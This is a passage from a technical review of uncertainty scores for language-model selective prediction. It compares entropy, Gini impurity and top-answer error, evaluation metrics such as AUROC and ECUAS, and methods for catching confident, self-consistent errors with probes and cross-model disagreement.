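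Tomov and colleagues blame the assumption about how models behave. Other research has found that models often adopt claims in the prompt even when these conflict with what they have learned. A suggestion can also sway a model that knows every right answer. If the prompt mentions Anna as a possible answer, the model may repeat her name because it is correct, or switch to Elsa for variety. If it repeats the suggested name 90% of the time, its score is 0.37 nats, the same as for the model that was guessing the year.

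Tomov and colleagues conclude that models should learn to represent their uncertainty during training. They cite Johnson and colleagues (2024), who train a model on pairs of independent answers to the same question. Seeing one answer helps the model predict the other only if it hasn't already learned the true distribution of answers. Yadkori and colleagues make the same comparison, but the model of Johnson and colleagues is trained to use the first answer as evidence, so the result depends less on how easily the model is swayed by whatever answer it is shown. This training requires at least two independent answers to each question, and most collections of questions have only one.

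## Does the choice change which questions are declined?

A system that has only one model's answer distribution needs a formula to turn it into a score. Changing the formula changes which questions the system declines at a given coverage only if the old and new formulas rank some questions differently. For many pairs of questions, all the usual formulas must rank the same question as more uncertain.

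### When the measures must agree

For questions with only two possible answers, top-answer error, Gini impurity and Shannon entropy all give the same order. If p is the larger share, top-answer error is 1 − p and Gini impurity is 2p(1 − p), and all three measures fall steadily as p rises from one half to 1. Any threshold on one therefore converts exactly into a threshold on the others. For example, a model declines the same two-answer questions whether the limit is 0.2 on top-answer error, 0.32 on Gini impurity or 0.50 nats on entropy.

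With three or more answers, the measures still agree whenever one distribution is plainly more concentrated than the other. To check, list each question's answers from most to least likely and keep a running total of their shares:

| Shares | Top answer | Top two | Top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 (Suez) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5 (Wimbledon) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

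The totals in the top row are never below those of the Suez question, which means the top row's distribution majorizes the Suez distribution. It scores lower on every measure: 0.30 against 0.40 for top-answer error, 0.46 against 0.54 for Gini impurity, and 0.80 against 0.90 nats for entropy.

To see why, start with the shares in the top row and move 0.1 from the first answer to the second, which gives the Suez shares. In general, moving a share ε from an answer with probability a to one with a smaller probability b lowers the sum of squares by

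2ε(a − b − ε)

This is positive as long as ε is smaller than the gap between a and b, so Gini impurity rises, here by 0.08. Entropy also rises, because −p ln p is concave. The largest share cannot grow, so top-answer error cannot fall. A series of such transfers can turn any distribution into any other that it majorizes. *Tight Bounds on the Rényi Entropy via Majorization* (2018) gives the same result for Rényi entropies of every positive order. Ties are still possible, since top-answer error is 0.4 whether the remaining 40% goes to one other answer or is split among four.

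The totals for Suez and Wimbledon cross, so majorization doesn't rank them. *Majorization precursors to supermodularity and subadditivity on the majorization lattice* (2026) describes majorization as a partial order on distributions sorted by size, and a partial order can leave some pairs unranked. According to *Majorisation as a theory for uncertainty* (2020), majorization gives a stronger ordering than any single entropy and is in a sense equivalent to all of them together.

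When the running totals for two questions cross, which question is safer to answer depends on how many answers the system may give. Suppose it may list k answers and has a loss of 1 if the right one is missing. It will list the k most likely answers, so its Bayes risk is one minus the running total at k. If one distribution majorizes another, its risk is therefore no higher for any k. The totals for Suez and Wimbledon cross. With one answer, the system has a 60% chance of being right about the canal and 50% about the tennis, but with two answers the chances are 90% and 100%.

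Majorization does not guarantee this for variance, disagreement weighted by meaning, or losses that differ between errors. Those scores depend on which answer has each share, as well as on the sizes of the shares.

### Three questions in three different orders

The measures can disagree sharply when the less likely answers are numerous. Take three questions:

- A has two answers with shares of 0.5 each.
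- B has one answer at 0.6 and eight at 0.05.
- C has one answer at 0.75 and twenty-five at 0.01.

| Question | Top-answer error | Gini impurity | Shannon entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.62 | 1.50 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.435 | 1.37 |

From most to least certain, top-answer error ranks them C, B, A. Gini impurity ranks them C, A, B, and entropy ranks them A, C, B.

If the system must decline two of the three questions, it answers A under entropy and C under Gini impurity or top-answer error. If the shares are accurate, its answer to A has a 50% chance of being right, and its answer to C has a 75% chance. If it must decline only one, it declines A under top-answer error, for an expected accuracy of 67.5% on the other two, and B under entropy or Gini impurity, for 62.5%.

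Entropy ranks C as so uncertain because of the twenty-five rare answers, which hold a quarter of the probability but contribute 1.15 of the 1.37 nats. This emphasis would suit someone who had to identify the answer from a list of candidates, since two guesses are certain to cover A but have only a 76% chance of covering C. It doesn't help a user who sees only one answer.

Defenders of entropy argue that so many stray answers are a sign that the model's 75% is too high. If they are right, entropy's choice could still be the better one, but only if C's top answer is right less than half the time (assuming A's shares are accurate). The model's probabilities would have to be far off for that to be true.

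All three measures rank C as more certain than B, although neither distribution majorizes the other. B's running total is lower than C's for the first four answers but higher at the fifth, 0.80 against 0.79. When running totals cross like this, measures can disagree about which distribution is more certain, but any particular two may still agree.

### What ten samples hide

A system that draws ten samples never sees twenty-five rare answers. It sees one of the 42 possible patterns of group sizes, from all ten samples agreeing to all ten differing. Comparing every pattern with every other gives 861 pairs, and the measures put only a few of them in opposite orders:

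| Measures | Pairs in opposite orders |
|---|---|
| Top-answer error and entropy | 64 |
| Gini impurity and entropy | 28 |
| Top-answer error and Gini impurity | 21 |

Even top-answer error and entropy rank only 7% of the pairs of patterns in opposite orders. Ties are more common, since 109 pairs have the same top-answer error. The 42 patterns produce 39 distinct values of entropy and 27 of Gini impurity.

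The measures also agree on the two most certain patterns, which are ten matching samples and a nine-to-one split. A cautious system that answers only questions with these patterns will therefore decline the same questions under all three measures. The measures start to differ on the next patterns. Top-answer error gives the same score to an eight-two split and an eight-one-one split, while entropy and Gini impurity rank the eight-two split as more certain. Entropy also ranks a seven-three split (0.61 nats) as more certain than an eight-one-one split (0.64 nats), while the other two measures rank them the other way round.

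Sampling also makes the two measures disagree less often about A and C. With exact shares, entropy ranks A as more certain, while top-answer error ranks C as more certain. If the system draws ten samples for each question, entropy ranks C as more certain about 43% of the time, because most of C's rare answers don't appear. Top-answer error ranks C as more certain about 69% of the time and ties the two in another 16%.

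Real questions are spread unevenly over the 42 patterns, and with some models most questions share a single pattern. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) measured the entropy of models' answers to questions about economics, business and medicine. Entropy was zero in about 90% of cases for Gemma 3 27B, but in only 20% to 30% for other models, including Olmo 3.1 32B and Mistral 3.2 24B.

If a model's samples agree fully on 90% of questions, a system that declines the most uncertain 10% will decline the same questions under any of the three measures. If it declines 5%, the choice of measure can affect only which half of that 10% it declines. If it declines 20%, half of the declined questions must come from the group in which every score is zero. *Semantic Energy* (2025) tested semantic entropy on such a group, using Qwen3-8B and two sets of questions, and found an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on both.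 Top-answer error and Gini impurity would have done no better, because they are also zero when every sample agrees.

### Comparisons on the same outputs

A fair comparison applies different formulas to the same answer distributions, but most experiments with language models change more than the formula. He and colleagues sort sampling methods by four design choices: how to decide whether two outputs are equivalent, whether to use only the shares or compare pairs of outputs, which outputs to compare, and whether to count a difference in full or by degree. Published methods often differ in several of these, so comparing them shows little about the effect of any one choice.

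The closest match to a fair comparison comes from automated grading. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertain Is the Grade?*, had 14 models grade students' answers to 14 assignments in subjects such as chemistry, mathematics teaching and essay writing. Each model graded each answer five times, usually on a scale from 0 to 3. They then scored the spread of the five grades with several formulas and ranked these, along with ten methods that compare the models' written reasons, by how well they predicted wrong grades. These are the average ranks out of 14, where lower is better:

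| Score | AUROC | Area under the accuracy–rejection curve |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | 4.71 | 4.91 |
| Top-answer error | 4.82 | 5.01 |
| Gap between the top two shares | 5.20 | 5.24 |
| Number of different grades | 5.86 | 5.75 |

Entropy came first on both, but with five samples, entropy and top-answer error never rank two grades in opposite orders by uncertainty. Five samples can form only seven patterns, and majorization puts all seven in a single order because their running totals never cross. Neither measure reverses that order, but top-answer error has more ties. For example, it gives the same score to a three-to-two split as to three matching grades plus two that match nothing else, while entropy gives them different scores. Entropy's small lead therefore comes from breaking ties and is not evidence about which measure would do better on questions like A and C.

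Of the four scores, only the gap between the top two shares can reverse the order of two patterns. It treats a three-to-two split as more uncertain than three matching grades plus two that each differ from all the others, because the top two shares are closer in the split. Some researchers prefer it because rare answers affect it less than they affect entropy. It did worse than both entropy and top-answer error here, although some of the difference could again be due to ties.

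Li and colleagues found strong correlations among these four scores. The choice of what to compare made a bigger difference than the choice of formula. The ten methods that compared the written reasons had average AUROC ranks between 6.97 and 9.95, and semantic entropy over the reasons came last. But the result depended on the model. In a case study of two models, comparing reasons worked better than comparing grades for Gemini 3 Flash, the best grader, and worse for Stable LM 2, the weakest.

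*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compares a wider range of scores, 46 in all, on responses from three older open models. The responses cover four tasks, including short factual questions, long factual answers and summaries of a supplied text. The paper also measures how similarly the best scores rank the same responses, averaged over the 12 combinations of model and task.

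String probability, the basis of G-NLL, had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 with CoCoA, which multiplies that probability by the average dissimilarity of other samples. Both correlated about as strongly with a third score based on whether alternative word fragments would change the meaning, perhaps because all three start from the model's probabilities. A score that measures how far the sampled responses contradict one another correlated only weakly with the other three.

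Even with a rank correlation of 0.78, two scores can lead to many different decisions. If the scores followed a joint normal distribution and a model declined a quarter of its responses using each score, about 67% of the responses declined using one would also be declined using the other. If it declined a tenth, the overlap would be about 56%. Real scores have ties and lopsided distributions, so these figures are only a rough guide.

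The best score also changed with the task. When Agnimo and colleagues kept the model and switched the task, two scores picked at random stayed in the same order about 55% of the time, barely more than chance. When they kept the task and switched the model, the figure was about 85% for short and long factual answers, but about 66% for the other two tasks. A score's success on trivia questions is therefore little reason to expect it to be the best one for summaries.

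### The missing overlap test

Nobody appears to have published figures on how many of the same questions a language model would decline under top-answer error, Gini impurity and entropy. Measuring this overlap would need no new samples. A researcher could take the grouped answers from an existing experiment, compute all three scores, and compare the questions declined under each at coverages of, say, 95%, 90% and 75%.

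Only the contested questions, which one measure declines and another answers, can affect the comparison. Suppose two measures each decline 250 of 1,000 questions, and 225 of those are the same. Each measure then answers 25 questions that the other declines. If 30% of the answers in one group of 25 are wrong and 50% in the other, the difference is five errors in 750 answers, or 0.7 percentage points of selective risk. The largest possible difference is 25 errors, or 3.3 points, which would occur if every answer in one group were wrong and every answer in the other were right.

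Drawing a second set of ten samples and recomputing the same measure would show how much the set of declined questions changes by chance. If the sets declined using entropy and top-answer error overlap about as much as two sets declined using entropy on different samples, switching measures changes little beyond what resampling would. Breaking ties at random many times would also keep the order of questions in the file from deciding which tied questions the system declines.

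Differences in selective risk need a similar check against chance. McCabe and colleagues checked differences in AUROC by running 100 simulated matches between each pair of methods, drawing each method's score from its range of plausible values.

The best evidence that the choice of formula can matter is still the Covertype experiment, which did not use a language model. Its classifier outputs a probability for every class, so its scores were not as coarse as scores computed from ten samples.

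### Entropy, margin and prompt variance in a safety task

Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, compared three uncertainty scores while holding the predictions fixed. Seven models that read images and text judged whether inputs from two collections were safe or unsafe. The researchers worded the instruction in 15 ways, recorded the probability of "unsafe" each time, and used the average as the prediction. They then withheld the most uncertain predictions according to one of these scores:

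- the standard deviation of the 15 probabilities
- the entropy of their average
- the margin of a single wording, which is high when its probability is near 50%

The table gives the number of times each score came first among the 14 combinations of model and collection:

| Loss on the retained predictions | Coverage | Standard deviation | Entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 50–100% | 2 | 11 | 1 |
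| Error rate | 90–100% | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Log loss | 90–100% | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Calibration error | 90–100% | 4 | 0 | 10 |

At 90% coverage, entropy gave the lowest error rate in eight cases and the standard deviation in six. At 95%, entropy gave the lowest in seven cases, the standard deviation in five and margin in two.

When there are only two answers, entropy and margin would rank inputs identically if both used the same probability, because the margin score is twice the top-answer error. Entropy did better on the error rate because it used the average of 15 wordings, while margin relied on one. For two of the seven models, that one wording separated safe from unsafe training inputs worse than chance. This happened because the researchers had selected it for low log loss, which it achieved through less confident predictions.

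The standard deviation measures something different, which is how far the wordings disagree. Its square is half the epistemic part of the uncertainty under Brier loss if we treat the wordings as candidate distributions. In all 14 cases, the model made more mistakes on the tenth of inputs with the most disagreement than on the tenth with the least. With Qwen3-VL-8B on one collection, for instance, the error rates were 46% and 17%. Yet declining by standard deviation usually lowered the error rate less than declining by entropy. When every wording gives a probability near 50%, there is almost no disagreement, but the prediction is still close to a coin toss.

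The result reversed on calibration error, the gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Margin usually came first, and entropy never did. The counts don't show how large the differences were, so some of these wins may be tiny.

### The loss inside the metric

That reversal follows a general pattern, in which an evaluation metric favors the uncertainty measure that is based on the same loss. If a researcher scores the answer to A or C by zero-one loss, keeping C is better, with an expected loss of 0.25 against 0.50 for A. If the researcher scores the model's full set of probabilities by log loss, keeping A is better, with an expected loss of 0.69 against 1.37 for C.

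Most benchmarks mark each answer right or wrong and report AUROC. Suppose two questions have error chances a and b, with a larger than b. Their relative order affects AUROC only if exactly one of the answers is wrong. The riskier answer is the wrong one with probability a(1 − b), and the safer answer with probability b(1 − a). The first probability is larger by a − b, so giving the riskier question the higher score raises the expected AUROC. For A and C, the two probabilities are 0.375 and 0.125.

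The uncertainty score that maximises AUROC is the true probability that the displayed answer is wrong. When exactly one answer is right and the system shows its most likely one, this is top-answer error computed from accurate probabilities. By a theorem of Hofman and colleagues, the same score is also best for the area under the risk–coverage curve under zero-one loss. A benchmark that marks answers right or wrong therefore favours top-answer error by design.

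If entropy beats top-answer error on such a benchmark, it is a better indicator of the chance of error than the share of ten samples that give the most common answer. That is no evidence that anyone should care about log loss. Similarly, a benchmark with partial marks favours measures that take the distance between answers into account. When Li and colleagues scored the grading models by the size of their errors instead of the number, entropy and top-answer error were practically level, with average ranks of 5.50 and 5.51.

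### Metrics that average over the cost of declining

AUROC and the risk–coverage curve also don't depend on the scale of the scores. A model that reports error chances of 1%, 2% and 3% gets the same result as one that reports 10%, 20% and 30% for the same answers, but a user who declines anything above 5% would accept all of the first model's answers and none of the second's. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, propose a family of metrics that reflect this difference. ECUAS stands for the expected cost of an uncertainty-augmented system, meaning one that gives an uncertainty score with each answer.

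The metrics are based on Chow's rule. Suppose the system reports a chance of error u and declining has a loss of ε. The user accepts the answer if u is at most ε and otherwise declines it. The evaluator doesn't know ε, so each metric averages the resulting loss over many possible values of ε.

The simplest version gives every ε between 0 and 1 equal weight and uses zero-one loss for the answers. Users with ε below u decline and lose ε, while the rest accept and lose 1 if the answer is wrong. Estienne and colleagues double the total so that an answer with u = 1 always has a loss of 1, which gives

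- u² if the answer is right
- u² + 2(1 − u) if it is wrong

If the real chance of error is e, the expected loss is u² + 2(1 − u)e. Its slope with respect to u is 2u − 2e, so the loss is lowest when u equals e, and the metric is therefore a proper scoring rule. The loss for a wrong answer equals 1 + (1 − u)², so this version is the error rate plus the Brier loss of the system's confidence in its own answers.

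A parameter n, which is 1 in the version above, determines how much weight different users get. Setting n = 0 weights each ε by 1/ε, which emphasizes users who would rather the model decline than risk an error. The loss is then u for a right answer and u − ln u for a wrong one. A wrong answer with a stated error chance of 1% has a loss of 4.62, compared with 1.98 when n = 1. Estienne and colleagues recommend n = 0 for high-stakes uses. As n grows, the metric approaches the plain error rate.

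They tested several models on 455 TriviaQA questions, marking the answers by hand because automatic marking was often wrong and changed the ranking of systems. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with three ways of obtaining its confidence, show how much the metric matters. Lower is better in every column:

| Source of confidence | Error rate | Area under the risk–coverage curve | ECUAS, n = 1 | ECUAS, n = 0 |
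|---|---|---|---|---|
| String probability | 0.119 | 0.025 | 0.182 | 0.272 |
| Model's verdict on its own answer | 0.119 | 0.026 | 0.205 | 0.573 |
| Stated confidence | 0.108 | 0.024 | 0.188 | 0.462 |

The three measures perform almost equally on the risk–coverage curve. With n = 0, string probability is far better than the other two, which more often assigned a very low chance of error to wrong answers. The choice of n can also change which measure is best. For the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, stated confidence was best with n = 1 (0.113 against 0.121 for string probability) but much worse than string probability with n = 0 (0.503 against 0.213).

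The evaluator still has to specify how bad each wrong answer is (the loss) and which users matter most, but ECUAS makes both choices explicit. With log loss instead of zero-one loss, the appropriate uncertainty score under the same construction would be entropy.

Under zero-one loss, entropy can't serve directly as u, because it is 1.37 for question C and a probability of error can't exceed 1. A researcher could use a separate set of questions to fit a curve that converts entropy into an error rate, and do the same for top-answer error. The researcher could then use ECUAS to compare how well each measure predicts errors, without penalizing entropy for its units.

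Estienne and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics may not suit someone who sets the threshold by trial and error and doesn't need to read the scores as probabilities. The risk–coverage curve is enough for such a user, like the company whose staff check one question in ten by hand.

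## Confident errors that measures of spread miss

Suppose someone asks when the Suez Canal opened, and a model answers 1859 in all ten samples. Top-answer error, Gini impurity, Shannon entropy, variance and disagreement weighted by meaning are all zero, just as they would be if the model had correctly answered 1869 every time. The system will therefore give the wrong answer, whichever of these measures it uses and whatever the threshold.

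Extra samples help only if the model sometimes gives another answer. If 1869 has a probability of 2%, it will appear in 18% of sets of ten samples and 87% of sets of a hundred. But a hundred samples will also include occasional wrong answers to questions the model gets right, so the ranking may not improve.

### How often models repeat the same wrong answer

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if fifteen samples all have the same meaning as the model's wrong standard response. They tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. For each model they built one test set whose wrong answers were all self-consistent and another whose wrong answers all varied between samples. These are the ranges of AUROC:

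| Score | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| String probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model's verdict on its own answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy does worse than chance on self-consistent errors for a simple reason. Every such error has an entropy of zero, so a right answer can tie with it or look more uncertain, but can never look safer. If a share z of the right answers also have zero entropy, the AUROC is z/2. (Two of the eight figures for semantic entropy are slightly above 0.5, presumably because its samples were not the ones that defined the errors.)

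Tan and colleagues studied nine Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The larger models gave far fewer wrong answers that varied between samples, but about as many that stayed the same, or slightly more. As models improve, measures of spread therefore miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

Reasoning before answering seems to have a similar effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match, using two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without first writing out a chain of reasoning. Turning reasoning on raised this chance in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on MATH500. The rise also appeared in all nine comparisons limited to problems that both modes often got wrong, which suggests that it isn't only due to reasoning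 models failing on different kinds of problems. Reasoning partly offset this effect by reducing the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right by a factor of 2.7.

Althoubi also cites Ding (2026), who found that on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time even when more than 80% of its samples agreed. Some of that agreement was about an option's position rather than its content, since shuffling the options lowered the majority answer's accuracy from 50% to 29%. Open questions have no options to shuffle, so the 48% figure may overstate the problem for them.

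### A correctness probe against semantic entropy

A probe can rank unanimous answers because it reads the model's internal activity instead of its samples. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (March 2026), Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues compared the two kinds of score on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They took 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ and MedicalQA, an existing set of medical exam questions rewritten to remove the answer options. They split each 1,000 into 700 for training, 150 for setting thresholds and 150 for testing. The probe is a logistic regression that predicts, from the model's activity just before it starts to answer, whether the answer will be correct. A second logistic regression combines the probe's prediction with semantic entropy.

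These are the AUROC figures on TriviaQA, with the rank correlation between semantic entropy and the probe:

| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe | Both | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 | 0.34 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 | 0.50 |

The better score depends on the model. For Qwen, entropy was almost zero on many questions, some answered correctly and some not. The probe's scores for these questions varied, and the wrong answers often had the riskier scores. With only 150 test questions, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.03 or 0.04, so Qwen's gap of 0.044 could easily be chance.

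Phillips and colleagues conclude that adding the probe generally helps, but their results are mixed when it is added to semantic entropy. The combination had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy alone in only 5 of the 12 pairings of model and question set. For Ministral on MedicalQA, adding the probe lowered the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.77 to 0.63. Against string probability, a weaker score that takes less compute, the combination had a higher AUROC in 10 of the 12 pairings. The researchers acknowledge that they fitted the combination on questions already used to train the probe. They consider the resulting bias mild, but it would make the probe look more reliable than it is and could give it too much weight.

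### The floor on achievable risk

Phillips and colleagues argue that AUROC does not show the failures that matter most in use, and they report two other metrics. One is the excess area, which is the area under the risk–coverage curve minus the area for a perfect ranking. Suppose a system gets three of four questions right. If the wrong answer ranks last, the selective risks after one, two, three and four answers are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, with a mean of 0.06. If the wrong answer ranks second, they are 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, with a mean of 0.27, so the excess is 0.21.

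The target-calibration error measures how closely a system keeps to a stated error rate. For a target of 10%, the designer picks the loosest threshold at which at most 10% of the answers to the calibration questions are wrong. If 18% of the answers to the test questions are then wrong, the gap is 8 percentage points. The metric averages the absolute gap over targets from 5% to 30%, so a system also scores worse if it declines more often than the target requires.

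Unanimous errors limit how far a threshold on entropy can reduce selective risk. Suppose that a model's samples agree fully on 300 of 1,000 questions and that 60 of those 300 answers are wrong. All 300 questions have zero entropy, so the strictest threshold that lets the system answer any questions lets it answer all 300, with a risk of 20%. Answering a random subset of them lowers coverage but leaves the expected risk at 20%. Suppose that a probe then splits the 300 into a safer half with 9 errors and a riskier half with 51. The system can answer only the safer half, which lowers the minimum risk to 6%.

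There was such a floor for Ministral on BioASQ, where the entropy-based scores could not bring the risk below 15% except at trivial coverage, while the scores that included the probe could. Adding the probe to semantic entropy slightly lowered AUROC, from 0.811 to 0.791, but improved the excess area from 0.132 to 0.114 and the target-calibration error from 0.071 to 0.061. Across all 12 pairings, the combination beat semantic entropy 7 times on excess area but only 5 times on target calibration.

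Phillips and colleagues limit their claims to short answers and small models, and note that larger models may fail differently. They also advise caution about results at very strict targets, because when a system can't meet a target and declines every question, they substitute the model's overall error rate for the missing risk. The probe also needs training questions with known answers.

### Consistency and truth

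Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*, reject semantic entropy and related methods, arguing that they sort a model's outputs into clusters and measure how compact those clusters are. A compact cluster shows that the model is stable, which is no evidence that it is right. They also criticize methods that ask a model whether its answer is true, which they say only test how close the answer is to the model's own beliefs. They exempt ensembles and predictors trained on known right and wrong answers.

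Part of their evidence is how little the methods agree. For each score, they listed the 10% of questions with the highest uncertainty, using Qwen2.5-32B and QASC, a set of school science questions. The lists for semantic entropy and the model's verdict on its own answer overlapped by only about 15%, compared with 10% by chance. Any change of formula on the same samples would probably alter the list far less. Two imperfect scores can each detect errors that the other misses, so the low overlap doesn't show that either is useless.

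A Bayesian could object that a good measure should reflect the model's confidence, and that a model confident in falsehoods needs better training. Chen, Da and colleagues accept the distinction but answer that a score that accurately reflects confidence in a falsehood doesn't protect users. The loss-based view accommodates both points because it separates the Bayes risk from the user's actual loss.

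The critics' central claim is too strong. Consistency is evidence of truth to the extent that a model's wrong answers vary more than its right ones, and AUROCs of 0.8 or more show that they often do. The best reply to the critics comes from Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, who proved that when questions have one right answer, a model with a low average loss can't often be confidently wrong. But the loss must be very low for their bound to be useful. In the earlier example, where 80% of questions had low entropy, the bound keeps errors among them below 5% only if the average loss is under 0.09 nats. A designer also needs questions with known answers to measure that loss, and could instead use those questions to count how many unanimous answers are wrong.

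The bound is compatible with what Tan and colleagues found, because confident errors can be rare among all answers and still make up most of the errors that get past a threshold.

Chen, Da and colleagues propose judging scores by how many errors they catch when they raise false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of right answers. Under this strict limit, the system declines only the most scattered answers, so a score could do well while missing every unanimous error. Coverage at a low selective risk would be a better test, because it penalizes a score for unanimous errors among the accepted answers.

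### Asking other models

When one model makes a mistake, another may not share it. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* compares a model's answers with those of a pool of similar models from different companies. The total score is the average dissimilarity between the model's answers and the pool's. Subtracting the dissimilarity among the model's own answers leaves the part due to disagreement with the other models.

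If one model in a pool of five always answers 1859 and the other four always answer 1869, that model's disagreement with itself is zero. Its average disagreement with the pool is 0.8 under all-or-nothing similarity. Like pairwise disagreement, this measure is the expected loss of a random answer, but it uses the pool's answers instead of the model's own as the estimate of the truth.

The test used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and took two samples per question from each. Compared with taking all ten samples from one model, this lowered the area under the risk–coverage curve from 0.254 to 0.208 on TriviaQA and from 0.304 to 0.206 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Among the 5% of responses with the highest agreement between a model's own samples, cross-model disagreement was clearly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. For GPT-4o on SimpleQA,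 the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70. But the gain in accuracy could be small, as in the rise from 69.0% to 70.2% at 80% coverage on TriviaQA.

The method fails when models share their errors, and the evidence on how often they do seems contradictory. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of the self-consistent errors of Qwen2.5-14B were also self-consistent errors of Llama 3.1 70B. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

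The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 9.6% is a share of all Qwen's confident errors, including those on questions that the larger Llama got right, while the 87% covers only models that were wrong. Multiple-choice questions also have few wrong options, so models will sometimes pick the same one by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) still finds more agreement on wrong options than chance would produce. Agreement is highest among accurate models, which are the ones a designer would want in a pool.

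Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out how much a second model can help. Suppose that two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and that their errors have correlation ρ. The share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each wrongly accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 4% of false claims. A correlation of 0.36 between their errors raises this share to 9.8%, and a correlation of 0.26 raises it to 8.2%. Using one type of probe, Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. In their data, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another type of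 probe, the share was slightly higher for different families. A more accurate second model is therefore likely to help more than an unrelated one. Across 15 open models, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

They also describe a check that needs no known answers. The system asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

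Tan and colleagues instead have a second model read the first model's answer, and use a probe on the second model's internal activity to predict whether that answer is wrong. The bottom row of the table above comes from this method. With Qwen2.5-7B as the first model and Qwen2.5-72B as the second, the best combination used none of the smaller model's activity.

### Questions that have no answer

A model can also give consistent answers to a question it should not answer. If someone asks how Napoleon Bonaparte celebrated the opening of the Suez Canal, any description of a celebration is wrong, because he died 48 years earlier. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) argues that a system needs one score for whether its answer is right and another for whether the question has an answer.

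He tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on two question sets. SelfAware mixes answerable questions with unanswerable ones, many of them philosophical. CREPE consists of real questions from an online forum, about a quarter of which rest on a false assumption. These are the AUROC figures for detecting the questions that have no proper answer:

| Signal | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
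| Model's confidence in its answer | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Words of the question alone | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Probe on internal activity | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |

The near-perfect results on SelfAware are misleading, since a simple word count achieves most of that performance without a language model. On CREPE, the probe is only moderately good, but confidence is hardly better than chance. Wagner computed confidence from a single answer and did not test semantic entropy.

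He then required a system to pass a threshold on each score. The rules allowed it to answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and at most half of the answerable ones it would get wrong. The test set contained only 16 right answers available to a system based on Llama 3.1 8B. Under these limits, the system gave 12 of them (75%), against 5 (31%) with a threshold on confidence alone. A learned combination of both scores gave 13, but it can't report the two kinds of error separately.

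Telling Llama to look for false assumptions worked badly when the instruction came with every question. Llama disputed 74% of the false premises in CREPE but also 57% of the sound ones. When the probe chose which questions came with the instruction, Llama disputed 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound ones.

### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration adjusts scores to match observed error rates. In the example with 300 unanimous answers, the top-answer error is zero but the true error rate is 20%. A designer who finds this on calibration questions can map a score of 0 to 0.2. If the other scores also rise, so that no two questions swap order, the map is monotone.

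The correction matters to a user who assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong answer and 0.1 to declining. With the original scores, the system answers all 300 questions and the total loss is 60. With the corrected scores, it declines all 300 and the loss is 30. If the system used the probe to answer only the safer half, the loss would be 24, with 9 from errors and 15 from declining the rest. A perfect score would reduce the loss to 6.

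No monotone correction can get below 30 here, because it leaves the 300 questions tied. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) split the gap between a real system and a perfect ranking into several parts, including unavoidable noise, the model's limits and errors in the ranking. They show that monotone recalibration does little to close the gap, and that only methods that use more information about each input substantially improve the ranking.

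Recalibrating the whole answer distribution can change which questions rank as more certain. A common method raises each share to a power and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the earlier example, question A has two answers at 0.5, and question B has one at 0.6 and eight at 0.05. Top-answer error ranks B as more certain. With a power of one half (a square root), B's top share falls from 0.6 to 0.30 while A's stays at 0.5, so A ranks as more certain.

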